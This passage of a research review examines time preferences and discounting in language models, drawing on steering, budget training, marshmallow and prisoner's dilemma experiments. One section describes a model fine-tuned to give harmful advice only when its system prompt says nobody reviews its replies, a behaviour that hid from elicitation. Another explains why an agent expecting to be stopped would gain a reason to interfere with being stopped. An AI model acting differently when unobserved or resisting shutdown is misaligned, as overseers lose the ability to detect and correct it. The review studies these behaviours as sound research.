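At the strongest settings, the vector added in the tests with general questions was 36% to 63% as long as the model's usual activations at that point. Changes this large can damage other abilities, as happened in a trip-planning test called TravelPlanner. The model planned 180 trips of several days and was scored on the share of common-sense checks its plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the score, but the strongest long-term steering lowered it, as did steering towards the short term. The researchers do not know which checks changed the score, so it is unclear whether the model planned further ahead or just wrote more complete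 plans.

A steering vector that works on average can also push some answers the wrong way. Earlier work found this in a Llama 2 model, and found that steering worked well on some sets of questions and badly on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of assistants, including those sets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

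Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that reliably changes a model's patience may therefore be only one of many that would, so finding one doesn't show that researchers have found the one place where the model stores its discount rate.

A prompt might produce the same changes as steering, but Mráz and Shenk did not compare the two. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows that a prompt alone can make models less patient. The researchers gave models Kirby's questionnaire, then repeated it after telling them that they were under pressure. All five models that had answered consistently the first time discounted more steeply the second time. They changed 55 answers in total, all from the later reward to the immediate one. Prompting models to be more patient seems less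 reliable, since Mazyaki and colleagues found that some models became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

Unlike steering, which lasts only while someone adds the vector, training changes the model itself. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adapt to the time available, measured in steps, tokens or calls to other software. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps where discounting had produced a "length tax".

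The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. During training, each attempt had one of six budgets. The researchers did not discount rewards, so any pressure to finish came from the budget. They compared several reward schemes, including these:

- Gate gives a reward of 1 for completing the task within the budget and 0 for anything else.
- Gate-Neg also gives −1 to any attempt that goes over the budget, even if it completes the task.
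- Trunc stops each training attempt when the budget runs out.
- Dual subtracts a penalty that depends on how often agents exceed that budget, plus another that depends on how far this attempt exceeded it.

Under Gate, the agent gets no extra reward for finishing early, and the cutoff changes from one attempt to the next. To do well, the agent has to read the budget and plan accordingly. A fixed habit of hurrying would lower its reward when the budget is large.

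The best schemes made agents more likely to succeed within their budget and less likely to exceed it. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that saw the same budgets but whose reward didn't depend on keeping to them. It used about as many resources with a small budget as with a large one.

The 9-billion-parameter agents trained with Gate, Dual and a third scheme also made more software calls per step when their budget was smaller. With a budget of 10 steps, they made about 1.9 calls per step in attempts that stayed within the budget, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The comparison agent made about one call per step whatever its budget.

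No scheme was best at everything. On average, success rates fell below the best rate at each budget by 2.9 percentage points for Dual, 3.3 for Gate, 6.0 for Gate-Neg and 7.6 for Trunc. Gate-Neg agents generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but may have become too hesitant near the limit. Gate probably did better than Trunc because it let agents go over budget in training, so they could learn from those attempts.

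The effects of training carried over to new budgets and new tasks. The agents handled budgets between and beyond the six used in training. With step budgets, they kept their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. On those tasks, the larger model's success rate kept rising as the budget grew past 29 steps, the largest used in training. The advantage remained in ASTRA, a different set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training.

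These new situations still had much in common with training. The agents in ASTRA acted by writing Python code, as they had in AppWorld, and the prompt still stated a budget. The researchers trained a separate agent for each resource, so the results do not show whether an agent that learned to save steps would also save tokens. The researchers also did not ask the agents to choose between sooner and later payments. An agent that plans well for both 10 and 32 steps has learned to fit its work to a deadline, and it can do that with any level of patience.

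### Installing a preference directly

A developer could also train a model on the choices that a particular preference implies. The closest example concerns risk. Buchanan and Foster, who measured how twelve models chose between investments, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They defined the value of an investment as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation, and β is the level of risk aversion. Suppose one investment returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 9% with a standard deviation of 25%. At β = 0.0001, their values are about 7.98 and 8.93, so the riskier one is better. At β = 0.0045, they are about 7.26 and 5.82, so the safer one is.

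For each pair of investments, the researchers calculated how likely a chooser with the target β would be to pick each one. They then trained the model until its own probabilities matched. They trained one version for β = 0.0001 and another for β = 0.0045, and tested both on pairs not in the training data.

The choices implied β = 0.000087 for the first version and β = 0.004560 for the second. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The differences are still small, at 13% and 1.3% of the targets, and the two models clearly had different attitudes to risk. Training also made the model less sensitive to an option's position.

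The same method could install a discount rate if the developer replaced V with the amount of money multiplied by its discount weight, such as δ^t, and trained the model on pairs of dated payments. But the experiment tested the model on new pairs of investments in the same format as the training pairs, and the model answered with a single letter. The experiment therefore does not show whether an installed preference would affect a model's advice about pensions or its behaviour as an agent.

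### A short-sighted habit that stays hidden

Fine-tuning can also give a model a preference that appears only in some situations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B to be "impulsive", meaning that it recommended quick fixes that do harm in the long term. It did this only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. A control version did not learn this behaviour.

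The researchers tried ten ways to bring out the habit without that system prompt. Five wrote the start of the model's reply, and five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. They collected 100 replies per method from each version. The impulsive version showed the habit no more often than the control did.

The two versions did respond differently to further training. The researchers fine-tuned both on 450 blatant examples of impulsive advice, without the special system prompt, and allowed only 5% of the parameters to change. The impulsive version learned the general habit of giving such advice faster than the control did. It did not learn other bad habits, such as flattery or hiding risks, as readily when trained on examples of those instead.

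A short-term tendency can therefore stay within its original context and still be easier for later training to spread. In this case, the researchers deliberately confined the tendency by training the model to behave normally elsewhere. Impulsive advice is also an imperfect example of time preference. A model that recommends a harmful quick fix may be giving little weight to the future, or it may just have learned to give bad advice.

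*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes several other experiments which found that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to make risky choices, and it described itself as "Risk-seeking" when asked about its attitude to lotteries. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when the model could learn the risky behaviour only through a steering vector. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and it could then report those weights fairly accurately.

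These models had a tendency that applied across the choices they were trained on, but the impulsive model's tendency depended on its system prompt. A model trained to discount steeply everywhere might well describe itself as impatient. If it discounted steeply only in certain contexts, how it describes itself in an ordinary conversation might not be a useful warning.

### Training on a known discount factor

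The missing experiment is to train copies of one language model with different discount factors (γ) and then ask them questions involving dates. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a guessing game with several values of γ, but they tested only how it played the game.

Researchers could start with a model that already asks for more money to wait longer, so that a discount rate estimated from its answers is meaningful. They would train three copies on the same task, with the discount factor γ set to 1, 0.95 and 0.9 per turn, and ask all three the same questions about delayed payments before and after training. If discounting over turns carries over to calendar time, the copies trained with a lower γ should become less patient about money.

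A lower γ also teaches a model to finish quickly, and reasoning less may by itself change the model's choices. To test this, the researchers could train a fourth copy to be brief by giving it a budget and a reward like Gate, with no discounting. If that copy became equally impatient about money, brevity would be a more likely cause than discounting. The researchers could also check whether training had shifted the copies' activations along a vector like Mráz and Shenk's, which might reveal a change too small to alter many choices.

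A second version would state the delays in days. The model would choose between payments after 0 to 30 days, and its reward would be the chosen amount multiplied by 0.99 for each day of delay. This would test whether a model trained on one discount rate applies it to longer delays and to other subjects, such as health. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.0117 per day stays within about one cent on the dollar of the training curve over the 30 days, so a model using either curve would earn almost the same reward. A dollar delayed by a year is worth 3 cents on the exponential curve and 19 cents on the hyperbolic one, so questions about longer delays would show which curve, if either, the model had learned.

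## Do language-model agents act on the time preferences they state?

No study appears to have measured both stated and enacted time preferences in the same models, so the answer seems to be unknown. In experiments where agents had to keep choosing to wait, most waited to the end, and one model's impatience came mainly from personas that researchers had assigned to it. When an agent acts short-sightedly, poor planning or random error may explain it just as well as impatience does.

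### Why a hypothetical answer may predict little

A model that chooses $100 now over $150 in a year gets no money and has nothing to wait for. A person answering the same question can at least imagine spending the money, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model.

A model's answer may also be advice, as in the test by Fish and colleagues, where models chose for a user. Good advice about money is weak evidence of how long the model would persist with a task whose reward came late.

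Alternatively, the models may be imitating people. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked the models about their answers, Qwen3, Gemini and DeepSeek's model all gave this explanation, and DeepSeek's model added that it had no use for money. If these explanations are right, the answers measure what the models have learned about human patience.

### Waiting for a marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could have a small treat immediately or a larger one if they waited. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) gave agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a similar choice. At each of about 20 steps, the agent was told that another minute had passed and answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

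The researchers varied four things:

- whether agents could see what others in their group had done
- whether they had to ask themselves questions before answering, or merely could
- the age in their persona (child, adult, senior or none)
- the persona's desire for sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none)

The experiment had 64 combinations with 300 runs each, or 19,200 runs in total. Agents waited to the end in 75.9% of runs and ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%. In the other 11.6% or so, they waited at first and ate later.

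The table shows how each condition changed the odds of eating in a given minute, for agents that had not yet eaten:

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Child | adult | 66.3 |
| Senior | adult | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets | craves sweets | 0.28 |
| No stated desire | craves sweets | 0.19 |
| Neutral about sweets | craves sweets | 0.03 |
| Alone | sees other agents | 0.78 |
| Must question itself | may question itself | 1.42 |

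An odds ratio of 66.3 means that if an adult persona had a 0.1% chance of eating in each minute, a child persona would have a 6.2% chance. Over 20 minutes, 98% of the adult personas would wait to the end, but only 28% of the child personas would.

Requiring agents to question themselves had a much smaller effect: 74.1% waited to the end, compared with 77.6% of those that could choose whether to question themselves. The researchers had expected the requirement to help, and suggest that deliberating early may draw attention to the temptation. Seeing other agents made even less difference: 75.4% of agents that saw others waited to the end, compared with 76.3% of agents on their own.

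Without an assigned age or desire, nearly all of this model's agents waited to the end. The overall figure of 75.9% therefore depends heavily on the mix of personas. Personas can also change a model's answers to questionnaires.

That default is still weak evidence of patience, because the wait was simulated in text. Waiting only meant writing another reply, so an agent trying to maximize its score had no reason to eat early. The original experiment is also famous, and the model may have learned that waiting is the admirable choice.

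A fixed discount curve also can't explain the agents that waited at first and ate later. With 20 minutes to go, an exponential discounter waits if 2δ²⁰ is more than 1, which requires a δ above about 0.966 per minute. Ten minutes later, the same agent values the 2 points at 2δ¹⁰, or at least 1.41, so it has more reason to wait. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters also find waiting more attractive as time passes, because the 1 point is always available immediately and the 2 points keep getting closer. Yet nearly half of the agents that ate had first chosen to wait. Their choices may have been partly random, or the growing record of earlier minutes may have changed how they responded.

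### The reasons agents gave for stopping

In Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the same researchers ran the task on eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the eight is among the leading models of late 2026. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6%. The paper gives 17.6%, which doesn't match its own counts. Seeing other agents had almost no effect on how often agents took the early reward.

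The researchers used another language model to classify what each agent wrote just before it ate. About 37% of the explanations described impulse or craving, 34% weighed costs and benefits, and 11% mentioned fatigue or boredom. Impulse or craving fell from 43% in the first few minutes to 16% in the last few, while weighing costs and benefits rose to 42% and fatigue or boredom to 20%.

The late explanations are hard to take at face value. An agent that eats with five minutes left gives up a doubled reward to avoid writing a few more short replies, so weighing costs and benefits should have led it to wait. The explanations also fitted the personas, with agents playing children writing mostly about impulse and those playing seniors mostly about costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore treat the explanations as behaviour to study rather than direct evidence of what caused the choice.

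### Impatience, poor planning or error?

Even a task with many decisions may not reveal an agent's time preference. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked open models to play an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. A worker who accepts an offer earns its wage every day from then on, so a patient worker holds out for a better one. The lowest wage a model accepts therefore implies a discount factor.

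For example, suppose the benefit is 100 a day, today's offer is 120, and tomorrow's is certain to be 200. Accepting today is better only if

120/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 200δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ is at most 0.2 per day. In the experiment, tomorrow's offer was uncertain, but the reasoning was similar.

The models' average discount factors were between about 0.2 and 0.8 per period. In the job version, a period is a day, so even at 0.8, a wage 30 days away would have 0.1% of the weight of today's. Cook and colleagues had expected impatience because developers train assistants to give satisfying answers quickly, without many follow-up questions, but their experiment did not test whether this training was the cause.

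Poor planning seems at least as likely an explanation as impatience. The researchers prompted the model to maximize its lifetime income, so its only reason to discount was the stated chance of dying each day, which they accounted for separately. A model that didn't consider tomorrow's offer would accept the 120 no matter how patient it was.

The estimates were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly every model even with the same framing. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of an asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. Many models also recognized the job search as a textbook problem. The task described a sequence of days, but the models only answered questions about imaginary offers and never had to wait.

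A smaller example shows why the explanations are hard to separate. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points on the next step, and it takes the 1 point in 40% of trials. At least four different agents would do this:

- **Impatient:** it discounts by δ = 0.6 per step, so the 2 points are worth 1.2 to it. It makes some mistakes because 1 and 1.2 are close.
- **Short-sighted:** it doesn't discount, but in 40% of trials it considers only the immediate result, which is 1 point for taking and 0 for waiting.
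- **Distracted:** it doesn't discount, but in 80% of trials it chooses at random, and half of those choices are the 1 point.
- **Imprecise:** it doesn't discount, but differences in value have only a weak influence on its choices.

The impatient and imprecise agents take the 1 point with probability σ(s × (1 − V)), where V is how much the agent values the other option and σ turns any number into a probability, as before. The precision s, which is how strongly values influence choices, is 2 for the impatient agent and 0.405 for the imprecise one.

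The agents differ when the offer changes:

| Agent | Takes 1 now over 2 next step | Takes 1 now over 10 next step | Takes 1 now over 2 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 40% | almost 0% | 12% |
| Short-sighted | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Distracted | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Imprecise | 40% | 3% | 40% |

An experimenter could not tell which agent was impatient from the offer in the first column alone. Making the later reward much larger identifies the agents that ignore it. Removing the delay then distinguishes the impatient agent from the imprecise one, and the short-sighted agent from the distracted one.

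Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a method that estimates all these tendencies together. The probability that an agent chooses a particular action is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/n

P_full is the probability that the agent chooses a given action if it considers every remaining round, discounting by δ per round. P_one is the probability if it considers only the immediate result, which it does in a share ω of decisions. The lapse rate ε is the share of choices made at random among the n available actions. P_full and P_one also depend on the agent's precision and on any tendency to repeat its last action.

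The researchers fitted this formula to choices by Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. In each game, the model and a scripted partner decided how much to contribute to a common good, how much to pay to avoid a shared loss, or how much to take from a shared resource. Varying the rewards and the number of rounds helps separate the explanations, as in the table. The researchers also repeated some situations ten times, because variation in choices across identical situations is evidence about precision and lapses.

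The full method predicted new choices better than a version that assumed nearly error-free planning over all remaining rounds. Abels and colleagues caution that it does not uniquely separate preferences from the way a model makes decisions. For example, an agent with δ = 0 makes exactly the same choices as an agent that always considers only the immediate result, so no choice data could distinguish them. The method also treats patience and full planning as more likely from the start, so its estimates will lean that way when the data are uninformative. No game lasted more than five rounds, so the results provide little evidence about long delays.

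### Choosing a shorter task

An agent might also prefer to finish early to avoid work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, then required them to do the version they chose. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

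Among tasks that needed about the same number of output tokens, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general measure of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that ran without reasoning, it was 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

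This is better evidence than a questionnaire that the model acts on a preference, because its choice determined what it had to do next. But the preference seems to be about the kind of work rather than time. Neither option offered a delayed reward, and a model that only wanted to finish early should have avoided long creative tasks as much as equally long tedious ones. Wang and colleagues call the result tedium aversion. A model might also choose a shorter list because it expects to make fewer mistakes, which would matter more for sorting words than for inventing jokes.

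A model that avoids repetitive work could look impatient in experiments such as the marshmallow task, where waiting means giving nearly the same reply up to 20 times. Researchers could test for this by giving agents something creative to do at each step. If the agents then waited longer for the same reward, at least some of their apparent impatience would have come from avoiding tedium.

### Comparing stated and enacted choices

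The closest comparison of stated and enacted preferences in the same models concerns money, other people and the environment. Abels and colleagues gave their three models 15 standard or newly designed choice tests as well as the games. All three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

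Poor planning cannot fully explain this gap. Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there was no future to discount or plan for. The language models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Statistical models fitted to choices in one game, however, helped predict choices in another. If time preferences behave similarly, an agent's behavior on one long task may predict its patience on another better than its answers to questions about money.

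The tests and games agreed more closely when the researchers told models what to value. The estimated preferences then followed the instructions in both settings, with correlations of 0.83 in the tests and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. A model told to be patient might therefore act more consistently than one given no such instruction, but this experiment did not include time preferences.

There is no correlation to report between the time preferences that models state and those they act on. Combining separate studies doesn't help much, because the marshmallow task cannot distinguish between the discount rates that models state. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found questionnaire rates of k = 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day. A hyperbolic discounter would eat immediately instead of waiting 20 minutes only if k were above 0.05 per minute, or 72 per day. That is tens of thousands of times higher than the stated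 rates, and more than 5,000 times the human rate of 0.013 per day. An agent with any of these rates would therefore wait.

A useful test would compare the choice a model says it would make with the one it makes when actually given the options. Researchers could ask a model whether it would take 1 point now or 2 points after a set number of turns, then give it that choice in a new conversation. They would vary the number of turns and the size of the later reward, and include offers with no delay to measure error. This would test patience over turns, but testing patience over days would require tasks in which the delay has real consequences, such as a choice between fixing a program quickly now and running a slower check that prevents failures next week.

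## Could a model discount the future because it expects to be stopped?

A model could, in principle, discount the future because it expects to be stopped. An agent that weights all times equally but has a 1% chance of stopping after each step makes the same choices as one that is sure to continue and discounts by γ = 0.99. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing the chance of stopping. The closest experiments are repeated games with a stated chance of ending. In one set of games, a Gemini model almost never cooperated when each round was likely to be the last, as theory predicts, while an OpenAI model kept cooperating. Other experiments found little response to the chance of ending, but one varied it only within a range where theory doesn't require a response.

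### Discounting as survival

Suppose an agent does not discount at all, but after each step it continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. It gets the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ². Its expected total reward is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent that never stops and discounts by γ maximizes the same expected sum as an agent that doesn't discount but stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that the two sums are equal for every policy and starting state, so the same policy is best for both agents. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is also the average number of steps before the second agent stops.

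The equivalence holds only if the agent's actions don't affect the chance of stopping and stopping is neither good nor bad in itself. It also requires that the agent maximize expected reward, so that a 50% chance of a reward of 2 is worth the same as a certain reward of 1.

### When the chance of stopping is unknown

An agent may not know how likely it is to stop. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 1% per step. Its chance of surviving the first step is 74.5%, so a one-step delay removes about a quarter of a reward's value. Its chance of surviving ten steps is 45.3%, and eleven steps 44.8%, so the eleventh step removes only about 1% of the remaining value, because an agent that survives ten steps almost certainly faces the lower risk. The value of a reward therefore falls quickly at first and slowly later, as in hyperbolic discounting.

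In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out which beliefs produce exactly the hyperbolic curve. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the process ends, given that it has not ended yet. If λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

Now suppose the agent does not know λ, and gives each possible value the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low hazard rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ from 0 upwards gives

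S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

On this account, the discount rate k is the average hazard rate the agent expects at the start. Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other discount curves. For example, if the agent believes all hazard rates from 0 to k are equally likely, the discount weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/kt.

Fedus and colleagues used this result to build the hyperbolic agents described earlier. Their agents combine many discount factors, which works because the average of γ^(kt) over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is the hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt). They tested the idea in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk.

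The agents trained without any risk of dying. In the test, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 estimated the average rewards of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was only slightly lower, at 0.235 against 0.266.

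In this experiment, the designers used discounting to prepare an agent for a danger it never encountered in training. The agent's choices reflected that danger, but nothing in the experiment required the network to represent a belief about dying.

The researchers also tested an agent that used hyperbolic discounting on 19 Atari games, and it beat the standard agent in 14. But an agent that learned values for the same range of discount factors and acted on only one of them did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning about several horizons, not from acting on a hyperbolic curve.

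### Separating impatience from expected stopping

Because the two sums are equal, observing an agent in one environment cannot show why it discounts. If it discounts by δ per step and also expects to continue with probability s, its choices depend only on the product δs. Three agents with a product of 0.9 would therefore behave identically until an experimenter convinced them that they would continue:

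| Agent | Reward needed to wait 10 steps instead of taking 1 now | Reward needed once sure of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient: δ = 0.9, s = 1 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Expects to stop: δ = 1, s = 0.9 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Some of each: δ = s = 0.949 | 2.87 | 1.69 |

An impatient agent and one that doesn't discount should both demand more reward for waiting when told they might be stopped, so this response alone can't distinguish them. With a stated 5% chance of being stopped at each step, the agent that doesn't discount needs a reward of 1.67 to wait ten steps rather than take a reward of 1 now. The impatient agent needs 2.87 times as much, or 4.79. Testing with a stated risk of zero is more informative, because any extra reward an agent still demands must have another cause.

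A weakness of this test is that telling a language model "you will certainly continue" might make it more patient just by bringing the long term to mind, as an instruction to be future-oriented can. An experimenter should therefore state several risks of being stopped and check whether the reward the model requires for waiting changes by the predicted amounts.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how much they gain from avoiding a stop. An agent that earns 1 per step and has a 10% chance of being stopped after each step expects to earn 10 in total. Reducing that chance to 1% would raise the total to 100, which gives the agent a strong reason to interfere with whatever might stop it. An agent that is sure to continue but discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step has no such reason.

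If the agent doesn't know the hazard rate, the passage of time provides another test. Take the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, with k = 0.2 per day. An ordinary hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. An agent that discounts because it might be stopped should still wait, because reaching day 30 lowers its estimate of the hazard rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows how the expected rate falls the longer the agent runs without being stopped. Under Sozou's assumptions it falls to k/(1 + kt), which after 30 days is about 0.029 per day instead of 0.2.

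The agent's chance of surviving one more day is then (1 + 0.2 × 30)/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 97.2%. The $110 is worth $106.94 to it, so it keeps to its plan and waits. A reversal would be evidence against this explanation.

Questionnaires for language models can't provide that evidence if each question comes in a new conversation. The model has no record of having survived 30 days, so it answers both versions of the question from day 0.

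### The agent stops, or the reward never arrives

Fedus and colleagues describe a hazard that the agent will not survive to collect its reward, while Schultheis and colleagues describe a hazard that the reward will become unavailable. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor who defaults and an animal whose food store is raided. The formulas are the same, but the risks affect different choices, because a lender loses one payment when one debtor defaults, whereas an agent that stops loses every later reward it must be running to receive.

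Neither risk involves disliking the wait itself. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes this explicit by splitting Sozou's hypothesis into two assumptions. The first is that people's estimate of their chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its amount multiplied by that estimate, with no separate discount for impatience.

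A user might ask a language model whether to take $100 now or $150 in a year. The user can collect the later payment even if the conversation ends a minute after the model replies, so the model's expectation that it will stop gives it no reason to recommend the $100, although doubt about the payer might. Likewise, an agent with a beyond-episode goal may not need to be running for that goal to be achieved, so it could expect to stop soon and still give great weight to the distant future.

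The discount rates that models state also seem far too low to reflect an expectation that the conversation will end. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated a rate of k = 0.0016 per day for three models, which would match a belief that a payment due in a year has a 63% chance of arriving. That could be a reasonable, if pessimistic, view of a payer. A model that expected to run for an hour on average, and counted only rewards received while running, would face a hazard rate of 24 per day, 15,000 times higher.

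An experimenter could separate the explanations by guaranteeing the payment in some questions, the model's continued operation in others, and both in a third set. If guaranteeing the payment alone made the model patient, its original choice would have reflected distrust of the payer.

### How likely must the next round be?

Repeated games are useful for studying expected stopping because the experimenter can state the chance that the game will end. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always gives a player the higher payoff in a single round, but in a repeated game the other player can punish it in later rounds.

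Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Let c be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − c) on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − c) ≥ 5 + c/(1 − c)

which simplifies to c ≥ 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (5 − 3), divided by the difference between the defector's payoff and the payoff for mutual defection (5 − 1).

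This assumes a player who doesn't discount. A player with a discount factor of δ per round needs cδ to be at least 0.5. A player who cooperates for this reason when c = 0.75 must therefore have a δ of at least 0.67, so cooperation at that level is a weak test of patience.

In theory, cooperation is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed, because if both players always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Below the threshold, no punishment is severe enough to keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round.

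### Ruthless Gemini, trusting OpenAI

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs in several tournaments. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten simple programs, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. One of the programs was Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Every player played all the others, and successful players gained copies over five phases while unsuccessful ones lost them. Before each move, the language models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. Their instructions were to maximize their total score.

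The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated, along with the average reward from each course against grim trigger:

| Chance of ending | Continuation probability | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

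In theory, cooperation need not change between the top two rows, because both continuation probabilities are above 0.5. They are also above 2/3, the threshold against Tit for Tat, where a player can do well at lower probabilities by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Gemini's small decline is still understandable, because the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 16 points to 4 and an imprecise player might defect more often. Two older models showed the same contrast. Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63.1% to 47.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

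At a continuation probability of 0.25, a player trying to maximize points should change strategy, and Gemini did. It made up two thirds of the final population in that tournament, while the OpenAI model died out after the second phase.

GPT-4o mini cooperated more in the shortest matches (95.7%) than in the longest (87.1%), although theory predicts less cooperation in shorter matches. Its strategy may hardly have changed. When matches have a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth when the chance is 10%. A player that opens by cooperating and later retaliates will therefore cooperate more often overall in short matches. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to keep opening with cooperation rather than to become more forgiving. After cooperating with an opponent that defected, it cooperated again 15.5% of the time in the longest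 matches and 16.7% in the shortest, although the second figure comes from only about six cases.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences in the table could be chance. Gemini's fall to 2.2% is probably too large to be chance.

### Random and fixed endings

If players know which round is last, theory predicts that they will defect in every round. Both should defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so both should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. A random ending avoids this because another round is always possible.

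Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared the two kinds of ending by repeating a 2005 experiment with people. They used payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, for which the threshold is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54. Six language models played games with continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and games with fixed lengths of 1, 2 and 4 rounds. The fixed lengths matched the average lengths of the random games. The table shows how often players cooperated:

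| Average rounds | People, random ending | People, fixed ending | Models, random ending | Models, fixed ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% | 38.4% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.0% |

People cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which crosses the threshold. The models' average cooperation barely changed, though five of the six cooperated slightly or substantially less.

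The top row is even harder to reconcile with theory. A game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game, yet the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described it as having a continuation probability of 0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompted the models to cooperate even though no more rounds would follow.

Their results for individual models show that this effect came from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time when the continuation probability was 0, but only 37.5% of the time when the instructions specified one round. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 62.5% and 25%. The other four models cooperated about 9% of the time on average under both descriptions. In the four-round games, those four cooperated less with a random ending (14%) than with a fixed one (18%), contrary to the usual theory.

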